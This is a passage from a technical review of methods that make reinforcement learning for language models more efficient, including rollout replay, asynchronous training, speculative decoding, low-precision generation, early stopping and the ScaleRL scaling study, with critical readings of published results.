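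The experiments suggest that RL with a pass-or-fail reward mostly sharpens the model, at least in short runs on small models, because it can reinforce only the successes that occur. Sharpening is still valuable, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. All six algorithms also stayed far below the base model's pass@256, so better algorithms could improve results a lot through sharpening alone. Going beyond sharpening seems to need partial credit, a teacher or a much longer run. Partial credit is easy to give in programming, where a program can pass some of its tests, but much harder where only the final answer can be checked.

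### Better tasks as a source of efficiency

A developer can also make RL more efficient without changing the algorithm, by finding better tasks. Suppose the model learns something from 20% of its rollouts on the current tasks. New tasks that raised this share to 60% would triple the number of useful rollouts for the same compute.

A perfect filter could make training up to five times as efficient on the old tasks, but only 1.7 times as efficient on the new ones. So the gain from an algorithm depends on the tasks researchers test it on, and the two gains don't multiply. SPEED, for example, was 3.0 times faster on DAPO's problems and 4.8 times faster on a collection called DeepScaleR, with the same 7-billion-parameter model and update rule.

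Tasks also become less useful during training. Zeng and colleagues found that prompts of medium difficulty became scarcer as their models improved, with most success rates close to either 0 or 100%. A curriculum can use the remaining prompts more intensively, as CurES does, but eventually the developer needs new ones. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes two methods that generate them automatically: SwS, which writes problems aimed at a model's persistent weaknesses, and WebRL, which turns an agent's failures into new tasks. Comparisons of RL compute alone leave out the compute and often human work needed to write and check such tasks.

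The effect of task variety is surprisingly hard to measure. Baroian and Berger trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did at least as well as with the full set of 13,000. Yu and colleagues report a similar result with a single example in place of 7,500. These results don't establish that variety is unimportant, because Qwen2.5 models can improve in mathematics even when the rewards are random, while Llama and OLMo models don't. Baroian and Berger therefore discarded their own tuning experiments on the Qwen2.5-Math model. SPEED and CurES used only Qwen2.5-Math models for their main results, so part of their measured speed-up may reflect how easily RL draws out what those models already know. On the Llama and Qwen3 models, Prompt Replay sped up training at first but didn't raise the final score.

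## Experiments on reusing old rollouts

A developer can also save compute by training on each rollout more than once. Most RL for language models uses a rollout for one update and then discards it. Even DAPO, which made 16 updates per batch, used different rollouts for each. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how wasteful this can be with a search agent. With 128 questions per batch, eight rollouts per question and up to five searches per rollout, the agent can make about 5,000 searches for one round of training. Researchers call reusing old rollouts experience replay, and it was standard in earlier RL, such as in agents that played Atari games.

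### Why old rollouts go stale

An earlier version of the model generated each stored rollout, and every update moves the current model further from that version. The importance-sampling ratio corrects for this difference on average. For a single token, the ratio is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. For a whole rollout, the correction is the product of the token ratios.

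Small differences compound quickly in that product. If every token in a 1,000-token rollout has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.7. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. PPO's usual clip would not affect any of these tokens, because each ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. But a rollout with a weight of 21,000 would almost entirely determine the update for its batch.

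GRPO and DAPO avoid such extreme weights by applying each token's ratio separately. However, a token's ratio doesn't account for how likely the current model is to write the text before it. This makes the update biased instead of noisy, and the bias grows as the rollout ages.

Advantages go out of date too. If a model solves a prompt once in eight attempts, GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of 2.6. If the model later solves the prompt six times in eight, the advantage of a correct rollout should be only 0.6. Finding the new value requires generating a new group of rollouts, which replay was meant to avoid.

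Ma and colleagues measure staleness by the effective sample size, the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ stored rollouts with whole-rollout ratios $w$,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\text{Var}(w)} \le n\,e^{-\text{KL}},$$

where KL measures how far the current model has moved from the old one over a whole rollout. Suppose that each token adds 0.001 to it. Then 1,000 stored rollouts of 1,000 tokens are worth at most 368 fresh ones, and 1,000 rollouts of 5,000 tokens are worth at most 7.

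### The most that reuse can save

Even if old rollouts were as useful for training as new ones, reusing them would save only generation time, which *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts at around 80% of training time. Using every rollout twice would then reduce the time per update from 100 units to 40 + 20 = 60, making training 1.67 times as fast. With unlimited reuse, the speedup could approach a factor of 5.

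The limits on the gain from reuse are much lower when measured in FLOP, because an update takes about three times as many FLOP as generation. Using every rollout twice gives a gain of 1.14×, and unlimited reuse gives 1.33×. These limits assume that training needs the same number of useful updates as before. They are higher for agents whose tools and environments take a lot of compute.

### Replaying successes

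The simplest buffers store correct rollouts for prompts that the model rarely solves. ARPO, a method by Yang and colleagues for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success to a group only when all the new rollouts fail. In a group with seven failures and one stored success, the success gets an advantage of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. Without the stored success, every advantage would be zero. *ExGRPO* (2025) stores rollouts from prompts that the model solves only some of the time and sorts them by how often it succeeded.

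*R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adds stored failures to groups where every new rollout succeeds. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 with replay and 35.6% without it. Removing replay lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 6.5 points.

That figure probably overstates what replay contributes. The method has two other parts, one that shows the model its past mistakes and one that ranks failed answers by their entropy. The drops from removing each of the three parts separately add up to 15.4 points, but the whole method improved on the starting model by only 12.8. JustRL, another model trained from the same starting point, scored 53.5% on AIME 2024 in the same comparison. The reduction in tokens that Jiang and colleagues report is in the finished model's answers (7,574 tokens on average for AIME, down from 12,270), not in training. Their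 reward also directly favoured short answers.

Replaying successes can't help with prompts that the model has never solved. It also does little in a large training set, where each prompt comes up too rarely to build a history of rollouts. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, tested ARPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. ARPO averaged 53.3 against GRPO's 53.8 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 62.2 against 61.7 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

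Other methods reuse the rollouts of an entire earlier run. *RLEP* (2025) collects rollouts from a model that has finished training, then restarts training from the beginning and mixes those rollouts with new ones. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trains Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on archives of about 4.1 million rollouts, without generating any more. Like distillation from a stronger teacher, these methods require an earlier training run, so they can save compute only on later runs.

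### Replay ranked by advantage

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, choose old rollouts by the size of their advantages. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model generates new rollouts, and the program drops every group in which all rollouts scored the same.
2. The program draws half as many old rollouts from the buffer as there are new ones left, with probability proportional to $\sqrt{|A_i|}$.
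3. One update uses the new and old rollouts together.
4. The new rollouts enter the buffer, and the program deletes any that are more than 10 steps old.

In a group with one success in eight rollouts, the success has an advantage seven times as large as each failure's. Replay therefore picks the success about 2.6 times as often as each failure, which gives rare successes on hard prompts more influence.

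Yoo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on mathematics for 200 steps, with three random seeds each. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 11.2% with GRPO to 11.8% with replay for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 15.9% to 16.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 27.8% to 29.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last gain is the largest, but it is no larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 1.0 for GRPO and 2.3 for replay). The share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose more, from 42.0% to 48.9%. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain in average accuracy.

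Some ways of reusing old rollouts hurt performance. Two simpler versions, which mixed old and new rollouts in one pool and ignored individual advantages, scored 0.8 and 1.8 points below GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model. Keeping rollouts for up to 60 steps instead of 10 lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, though with only one seed.

This form of replay adds compute at each step, because the model still generates as many new rollouts and also trains on old ones. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the updates processed 1.29 times as many tokens over 200 steps. By the usual rule of thumb, that raises total FLOP by about a fifth. If generation takes 80% of the time, it adds about 6% to training time. On four competition benchmarks, replay led GRPO by 2.05 points after the same number of steps, but by 0.75 points after the same amount of compute on updates.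 In the equal-compute comparison, the model trained with replay had seen 86% as many training prompts as the GRPO model, so it needed slightly fewer new rollouts.

Ma and colleagues multiply each rollout's priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is its age in updates and $\tau$ sets the speed of decay, instead of deleting rollouts at a fixed age. A rollout that starts with seven times the priority of a new one falls below it after about $2\tau$ updates. They tested this on eight agent, reasoning and mathematics tasks with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Scores rose by 46% on a search task and by 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while ranked replay without the decay consistently hurt performance. These are relative gains, which look large when the baseline rarely succeeds (a rise from 10% to 47% would be a gain of about 370%). The method also uses more compute because it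 makes extra updates on old rollouts.

### Replacing groups that give no signal

Mao and colleagues' method, Group Prioritized Off-Policy Optimization (POPO), replaces useless groups with recent useful ones. Suppose a step draws 100 prompts and only 45 give mixed results. GRPO trains on all 100 groups, although 55 provide no training signal. DAPO keeps generating until it has 100 useful groups, which takes about 222 prompts at the same rate. POPO keeps the 45 and adds the 55 newest useful groups from earlier steps. If the previous two steps also produced 45 useful groups each, all the replacements are at most two steps old.

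POPO stores whole groups, so each rollout's advantage still comes from a comparison with rollouts of the same model. For each token of a stored rollout, it maximises

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\beta}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that generated the rollout, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model at the start of the current step, and $\rho_t$ measures how much the token's probability has changed since then. Suppose that a token's probability was 0.20 when the model generated it, 0.25 at the start of the step, and 0.27 now. The fraction in front is 1.25 and $\rho_t$ is 1.08, which is within the clip limits. The ratio measured from $\pi_\beta$ would be 1.35, and clipping would drop the token from the update if its advantage were positive, even though the current step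 had barely changed the token's probability.

Mao and colleagues compared POPO with GRPO and DAPO on four combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics (five benchmarks) | 53.8 in 16 hours | 55.1 in 30 hours | 55.1 in 16 hours |
| 7B, mathematics (five benchmarks) | 61.7 in 31 hours | 63.2 in 55 hours | 63.3 in 34 hours |
| 3B, Countdown puzzles | 51.6 in 2.8 hours, 205,000 rollouts | 61.5 in 5.6 hours, 877,000 rollouts | 60.4 in 3.2 hours, 205,000 rollouts |
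| 3B, geometry with images | 44.9 in 6.8 hours, 492,000 rollouts | 50.6 in 11.2 hours, 1,438,000 rollouts | 50.0 in 6.8 hours, 492,000 rollouts |

POPO scored within about a point of DAPO on every task and, where the table gives totals, used roughly a quarter to a third as many rollouts. Hardware time fell by a smaller factor of 1.6 to 1.9, which would equal about four to five and a half months of compute growth at the fourfold yearly rate. POPO matched plain GRPO's score in 40–70% of the steps. Adding a method that predicts which prompts will be useful sped POPO up further, so reuse and better prompt selection can partly complement each other.

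The results depended on using recent replacements and correcting for their age. Training collapsed when Mao and colleagues drew stored groups at random from a buffer ten times as large as a batch. It also collapsed when they treated stored rollouts as if the current model had generated them. Clipping relative to $\pi_\beta$ avoided a collapse but slowed learning.

### Training designed for old rollouts

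Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, replaced the policy gradient with a loss that doesn't assume fresh rollouts. Their method, OAPL, sets a target for how much more or less likely each rollout should become, relative to the model that generated it. For $n$ rollouts on a prompt, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} - \big(R_i-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{R_i/\beta}\right).$$

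In this formula, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollouts, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from it. With two correct rollouts out of four and $\beta = 1$, $\hat V$ is 0.62. The targets are then +0.38 for the correct rollouts and −0.62 for the wrong ones, so the correct ones should become 1.46 times as likely and the wrong ones 0.54 times as likely. Once a rollout reaches its target, it has no further effect on the weights, however often training reuses it. Because the loss uses the logarithm of the ratio, a ratio of 21,000 counts as only about 10.

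In the mathematics experiment, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, sending new weights to the rollout generator only every 50 updates. In their GRPO baseline, the generator was never more than one update behind. Over three runs, OAPL had a higher average score than GRPO on each of three sets of competition problems from 2025, and it also remained stable with a gap of 100 updates. GRPO's entropy collapsed and OAPL's did not, so a baseline better protected against collapse might have scored closer to OAPL. Both methods improved pass@k over the starting model for up to 256 attempts, unlike the RL-trained models that Yue and colleagues tested. The experiment shows that OAPL can learn from old rollouts, but it doesn't measure whether this reduces the number of rollouts needed.

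In the coding experiment, Ritter and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model, generated eight rollouts per prompt, dropped the prompts with no correct answer, and trained for about 400 updates without generating new rollouts. They then generated rollouts for 4,000 of the prompts and trained on those four times. The resulting OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO, on 279 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. OAPL used about 200,000 rollouts and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early rollouts count as half.

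OAPL saved less compute than rollouts, because it trained on some rollouts four times. If the second round also used eight rollouts per prompt, the updates processed up to about 300,000 rollouts, counting repeats. By the usual rule of thumb, the roughly threefold saving in rollouts is then about a twofold saving in FLOP. Ritter and colleagues reported whichever of four checkpoints scored best on the test problems, which slightly favours OAPL. They couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured themselves.

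### Hardware time, long runs and agents

Tian and colleagues report the largest test by hardware, on up to 128 GPUs. Their system, ReFlow, fills each batch with a mixture of new, slightly old and replayed rollouts, and moves GPUs between generation and updates as the workload changes. Its throughput was up to 2.06 times that of other systems, on both single-answer problems and multi-turn agent tasks, with similar or better final performance. Part of this gain comes from the flexible use of GPUs rather than from replay. Higher throughput speeds up learning only if the model still learns enough from the replayed rollouts. When Tian and colleagues simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts with a 4-billion-parameter model, learning slowed and the final score fell.

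The tests of POPO, OAPL and ranked replay all used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Yoo and colleagues stopped at 200 steps, which is too few to show whether replay changes the performance ceiling. Replay might lower the ceiling, since even Baroian and Berger's prompt replay, which reuses only the prompts, levelled off below the baseline.

Multi-step agent tasks have the most to gain from reuse, because each rollout takes so much time and compute. The ReFlow experiments and those of Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that replay works on such tasks, whereas Mao and colleagues and Ritter and colleagues tested only mathematics, coding and puzzles. But long rollouts also go stale sooner. If stored rollouts are 100,000 tokens long instead of 1,000, the model can drift only a hundredth as far per token before the bound on effective sample size falls to the same level.

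## Experiments on reducing wasted rollout compute

Replay can replace only some fresh rollouts, so RL still has to generate mostly new data. Much of the generation time is wasted because chips sit idle until the longest rollout finishes, spend more time moving data than calculating, or continue attempts that have already failed.

### Where the time goes

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for training two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 32 GB200 GPUs. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives similar figures for the first stage of RL on two models.

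| Training run | Generation | Update | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso and colleagues, base model | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Iso and colleagues, reasoning model | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8B | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B mixture of experts | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The last column includes loading new weights into the generators and, in Iso and colleagues' runs, recomputing token probabilities in the training software. Scoring took about 11 seconds over 150 steps in the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*. In the second stage, as the reasoning grew longer, generation's share of the time rose to 81% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one.

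Rollout length probably explains much of the spread in published figures for generation's share. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 methods in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* and cite figures of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. They themselves measured 49% on ordinary responses and 58% on long reasoning.

These generation times include time spent waiting for the slowest rollouts to finish. In one step of training Llama-3.1-8B, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. The chips therefore spent three quarters of the generation phase on the last 1% of rollouts, with most of their capacity idle.

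### Keeping the hardware busy

In synchronous training, the generators finish a whole batch before the update starts, and they can't start the next batch until the weights are updated. Adding GPUs helps less and less, because each one has fewer rollouts to process together. Asynchronous training runs generation and updates at the same time on separate GPUs, but the trainer learns from rollouts of an older model. *Li²SAO* (2026) calls the difference between the two model versions the policy lag.

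PipelineRL, a system from ServiceNow, reduces the lag by changing the weights in the middle of a rollout:

1. Each generator works on a fixed number of rollouts and starts a new one whenever one finishes.
2. Finished rollouts enter a queue, from which the trainer takes a batch for each update.
3. After every update, the generators pause briefly, load the new weights, and continue each unfinished rollout from where it stopped.

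Suppose a rollout takes as long as four updates. Versions 10, 11, 12 and 13 of the model might each generate a quarter of it. If version 14 is then trained on it, the first quarter is four updates old and the last quarter is one update old.

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with 128 H100 GPUs, 48 for generation and 80 for updates. The model reached the same rewards about twice as fast as it did with synchronous training at 32 updates per batch, the strongest stable baseline. Training with 64 updates per batch diverged. However, they estimated the baseline's speed on 128 GPUs from smaller-scale measurements.

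The gain came from generating more rollouts per hour, not from learning more from each one. In a simulation in the same paper, 44 GPUs with a constant supply of rollouts generated 92% as many tokens per second as 128 GPUs whose batches gradually emptied, so the other 84 GPUs could work on updates the whole time.

Accuracy does not seem to have suffered. A longer PipelineRL run scored 84.6% on MATH500 and 19.8% on AIME 2024, against about 82% and 20% for a published model trained from the same base. Some tokens had been generated about 50 model updates earlier, but measured by effective sample size, the data were about as on-policy as in synchronous training with eight updates per batch.

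The generators also keep their cache, the stored intermediate results for tokens already processed, even though older weights produced it. Piché and colleagues found that recomputing the cache after each update brought the rollouts only slightly closer to those of the current model. *Motif 3* (2026) also keeps the old cache but discards rollouts more than one update old. A strict age limit could remove mostly long rollouts and so shift training towards shorter tasks.

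Reported gains from other asynchronous systems range from small to very large, partly because their baselines differ. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold gain in throughput for AReaL and a 10.7-fold improvement in step time for LlamaRL, which trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s. StreamRL, which sends each finished rollout straight to the trainer, was up to 2.12 times as fast as a standard system but at most 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its own developers built.

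### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a cheaper draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one run instead of running once for each. If the draft model gave a token probability $p$ and the main model gives it $q$, the program keeps the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

As *SPEC-RL* (2025) explains, this way of keeping or replacing draft tokens reproduces the main model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the draft model gives two tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, while the main model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The draft model proposes A half the time, and the program keeps it in 80% of those cases, so A appears 40% of the time. The program keeps every proposed B and replaces each rejected A with B, so B appears 60% of the time.

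Iso and colleagues used a small draft model that proposed three tokens at a time. For the base model, generation fell from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds per step, a gain of 1.77. Generation had taken 66% of the step, so the limit on partial savings predicts an overall gain of

$$\frac{1}{0.34 + 0.66/1.77} \approx 1.40.$$

Speculative decoding gave a measured speedup of 1.41 times, equal to about three months of compute growth at the rate of fourfold a year. Even if generation took no time, the speedup would be at most about 3 times. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 3% to 33%, along nearly the same curve with and without speculative decoding.

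Poor drafts can slow training. When Iso and colleagues drafted by matching short sequences of earlier tokens, generation took 1.4 times as long for the base model and twice as long for the reasoning model. Drafting seven tokens at a time with the small model also slowed the reasoning model, because checking the extra tokens took more time than the accepted ones saved.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that the method also works in larger runs, making generation about twice as fast and training 1.7 times as fast overall. These figures imply that generation originally took about 82% of training time, which is plausible for long reasoning.

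Old rollouts can serve as drafts too. *SRT* (2026) found that a model's responses to the same question are often very similar from one pass through the data to the next. *SPEC-RL* keeps the part of an old rollout that is consistent with the current model and generates only the rest. *Beat the long tail* (2025) drafts from recent rollouts and drafts more for the longest responses, which reduced generation time by over 30% with the same reward curve. Unlike ordinary replay, these methods check the old tokens against the current model before training on them.

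Speculative decoding reduces the GPU-hours a training run takes but slightly increases the FLOP, because the main model still processes every token in the final rollout, as well as the draft tokens it rejects.

### Generating with less precise numbers

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data chips have to move. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this against 16-bit generation on H100 GPUs in *FP8-RL*. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the model's weights and calculations made generation 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For the smaller model, storing only the cache in 8 bits made generation 38% faster, and doing both made it 44% faster. The 16-bit cache had been running out of memory, which forced the generators to interrupt rollouts and repeat work.

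But the generator then gives tokens slightly different probabilities from the model in the training software. Small differences exist even when both use 16 bits, and *QaRL* (2026) notes that they become much larger when only the generator uses fewer bits. These differences compound over a long rollout, as they do when a rollout goes stale.

*Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares final scores from using 8-bit numbers only in generation with those from using them in both generation and training. The second version still keeps a 16-bit master copy of the weights.

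| Model and maximum rollout length | 16-bit | 8-bit generation only | 8-bit for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K tokens | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8K | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 8K | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16K | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 16K | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 16K, harder problems | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

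Matching the precision prevented the collapses, but final scores were still 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with 16-bit training in five of the six comparisons. The overall speedup was only 1.16x for Qwen3-8B with 8K rollouts on H100s, equivalent to about five or six weeks of compute growth. That speedup is not worth the lost accuracy if the loss persists in longer runs.

Qiu and colleagues had more success with 8-bit generation alone, because they corrected each token's weight by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2. The 8-billion-parameter model then learned about as well as with 16-bit generation, but its accuracy fell without the correction. Even with it, one run of the mixture-of-experts model crashed after about 700 steps, while a run that used 8-bit numbers for both generation and training remained stable.

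### Ending rollouts early

Limiting rollout length saves both generation and update compute, because the trainer has fewer tokens to process. Gholipour and colleagues describe DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first, then 16,000 and finally 24,000. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1% in about 3,800 A100-hours. The developers estimated that training with the full length from the start would have taken 70,000 A100-hours, about 18 times as many, but nobody carried out that run.

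Counting rollouts that reach a length limit as failures teaches the model to be brief, even on problems that need more reasoning. Ignoring them, as DAPO's first change does, avoids this but wastes the compute used to generate them. A developer can also insert an instruction to answer at once, which gives the rollout a real score but trains the model to answer from incomplete reasoning.

Another option is to pause long rollouts and resume them in a later step. According to Gholipour and colleagues, this method was used to train Kimi k1.5 with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A related method, APRIL, starts more rollouts than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and saves the unfinished ones to resume later. In models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, it raised throughput by 22.5% on average, and final accuracy was slightly higher. The resumed rollouts are partly off-policy, as in PipelineRL.

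Early stopping ends rollouts that look hopeless before they reach the limit. ESPO, another method in the survey, chooses which rollouts to stop using the model's token probabilities and a critic's estimate of success, and counts every stopped rollout as a failure. Training with ESPO generated over 20% fewer tokens, and the model scored 46.3% on AIME 2024. Stopping the same share of rollouts at random gave 42.4%, so the choice of which ones to stop mattered. About 2.7% of the stopped rollouts would have succeeded. If training time falls in proportion to tokens, the gain is a factor of about 1.25, or two months of compute growth.

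A developer can also vary the number of rollouts per prompt instead of their length. The method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) generates rollouts in rounds and gives more of them to prompts whose results vary, leaving the GRPO update unchanged. VIGOR, by Gholipour and colleagues, also starts with a few trial rollouts per prompt, and it reached its target accuracy in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts. The gain would overlap with the gain from filtering out prompts that give no signal.

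### Slow tools and very long agent rollouts

Agents add another delay because they have to wait for web pages, tests and other programs. In a coding task profiled in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. A few rollouts needed far more reasoning than the rest, and some tool calls took far longer than others. Faster generation reduces the time spent on reasoning but not the time spent waiting for tools.

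Some systems wait for a whole group of tools to respond before continuing any of the rollouts, which *RollArt* (2025) found added up to 21.3% to rollout time. Continuing each rollout as soon as its own tool responds avoids that delay. Long agent rollouts also fill the generators' memory. When a generator drops a rollout's cache to make room, it later has to process all the earlier text again. *WAR* (2026) notes that adding more workers doesn't solve this if the system assigns rollouts to them badly.

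*BatchGen* (2026) reduced generation time by 5–10% by spreading the remaining rollouts across idle GPUs once at most eight very long ones were left. *AgentMath* (2025) reports a larger speedup of 2.2 to 2.5 times from splitting rollouts into segments, with limits on both tokens and tool calls, and continuing unfinished rollouts in later steps. Stopping rollouts early is riskier in agent tasks than in mathematics problems, because an agent can often recover from a mistake late in a task.

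### Which savings can continue

Speculative decoding and better scheduling can reduce the compute time needed for training without changing what the model learns. Asynchronous training and low-precision generation have the same aim, but they make the data slightly off-policy, which can affect the result. Length limits, early stopping and adaptive numbers of rollouts change what the model learns from, so they might raise or lower its final performance as well as save compute. Few experiments measure both effects. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods, with reports of only faster execution for 50, only a gain in learning for 17, and both for 12.

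Keeping GPUs busier stops helping once they are in use all the time. Precision can be lowered only a few more steps, from 8 bits to 4 and perhaps below, and Qiu and colleagues mention reports of instability at 4 bits. Draft models can keep improving, but they speed up only generation, so the time spent on updates and other work limits the total gain. Longer rollouts would raise that limit by making generation a larger share of the training time, but they would also make training slower before any speedup.

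Many of these savings also overlap. In a test by Iso and colleagues, speculative decoding made synchronous training of the reasoning model 1.35 times as fast, but asynchronous training only 1.24 times as fast, because much of the generation already ran during updates. If that 1.24-fold speedup came on top of PipelineRL's twofold gain, training would be about 2.5 times as fast, equivalent to eight months of compute growth. But projects such as *Motif 3* and *Intern-S2-Preview* already use some of these methods, so they have less left to gain.

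## Whether gains found in small experiments hold at large scale

The speedups from faster generation, like most of the gains from new losses, curricula and replay, were measured in short runs on fairly small models. A method that leads early in training may stop improving sooner than a slower one. The most thorough test of whether early leads last is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who did much of the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

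### A learning curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them as a test. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They described the average pass rate $R_C$ after $C$ GPU-hours with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

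Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1.92$, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about ten times the compute. The fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because progress in that period doesn't follow the curve.

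Two versions of ScaleRL that differ in batch size show how such curves can cross. With 768 rollouts per update, the fitted values are $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. With 2,048 rollouts, they are $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$. The paper doesn't list $R_0$, so suppose that both versions start at 0.30. After 5,000 GPU-hours, $(2{,}542/5{,}000)^{1.92}$ is about 0.27, so the small-batch version has made $1/1.27 = 79\%$ of its total gain and stands at $0.30 + 0.79 \times 0.31 = 0.54$. The same calculation gives the other values:

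| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts per update | 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. With a starting pass rate of 0.20, they would cross at about 45,000, and with 0.40, at about 30,000. A developer who stopped the comparison at 20,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the smaller batch.

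A compute-equivalent gain would also be misleading here. The small-batch version looks 2.2 times as efficient at a pass rate of 0.60, which it reaches after about 15,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch version reaches after about 33,000. But the small-batch version never reaches 0.62, which the large-batch version reaches after about 49,000 GPU-hours.

### Testing one choice at a time

Khatri and colleagues started from a baseline close to GRPO, with DAPO's separate clip limits. They changed one design choice at a time in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained for longer when a change proved stable. They combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then ran leave-one-out tests that returned one choice at a time to its baseline setting. Each of these runs used 16,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on 80 GPUs.

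| Design choice | Effect of adding it to the baseline | Effect of removing it from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower |
| 32-bit numbers in the model's output layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| PipelineRL's continuous generation instead of separate batches | Much faster, slightly higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
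| Averaging the loss over all tokens for a prompt | Highest ceiling of three options | Similar ceiling |
| Leaving out prompts whose rollouts all score the same | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Normalising advantages over the whole batch | No clear difference | Similar ceiling |

A simple curriculum that permanently drops any prompt the model already solves at least 90% of the time also did better in the short tests, and it raised the fitted ceiling.

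The largest gain with a clear figure came from higher numerical precision. The generation and training software assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and this mismatch is worst in the output layer. Using 32-bit numbers in that layer reduces the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling by nine points.

### Speed or ceiling

Khatri and colleagues conclude that loss aggregation, normalisation, the curriculum and the off-policy method mainly affect training speed and have little effect on the performance ceiling. Their own short tests don't fully support this, since loss aggregation and the curriculum both moved the fitted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues are also inconsistent about PipelineRL, the off-policy method. They list it under efficiency in the paper's summary and conference slides, but write in an appendix that it is one of very few choices that change the ceiling.

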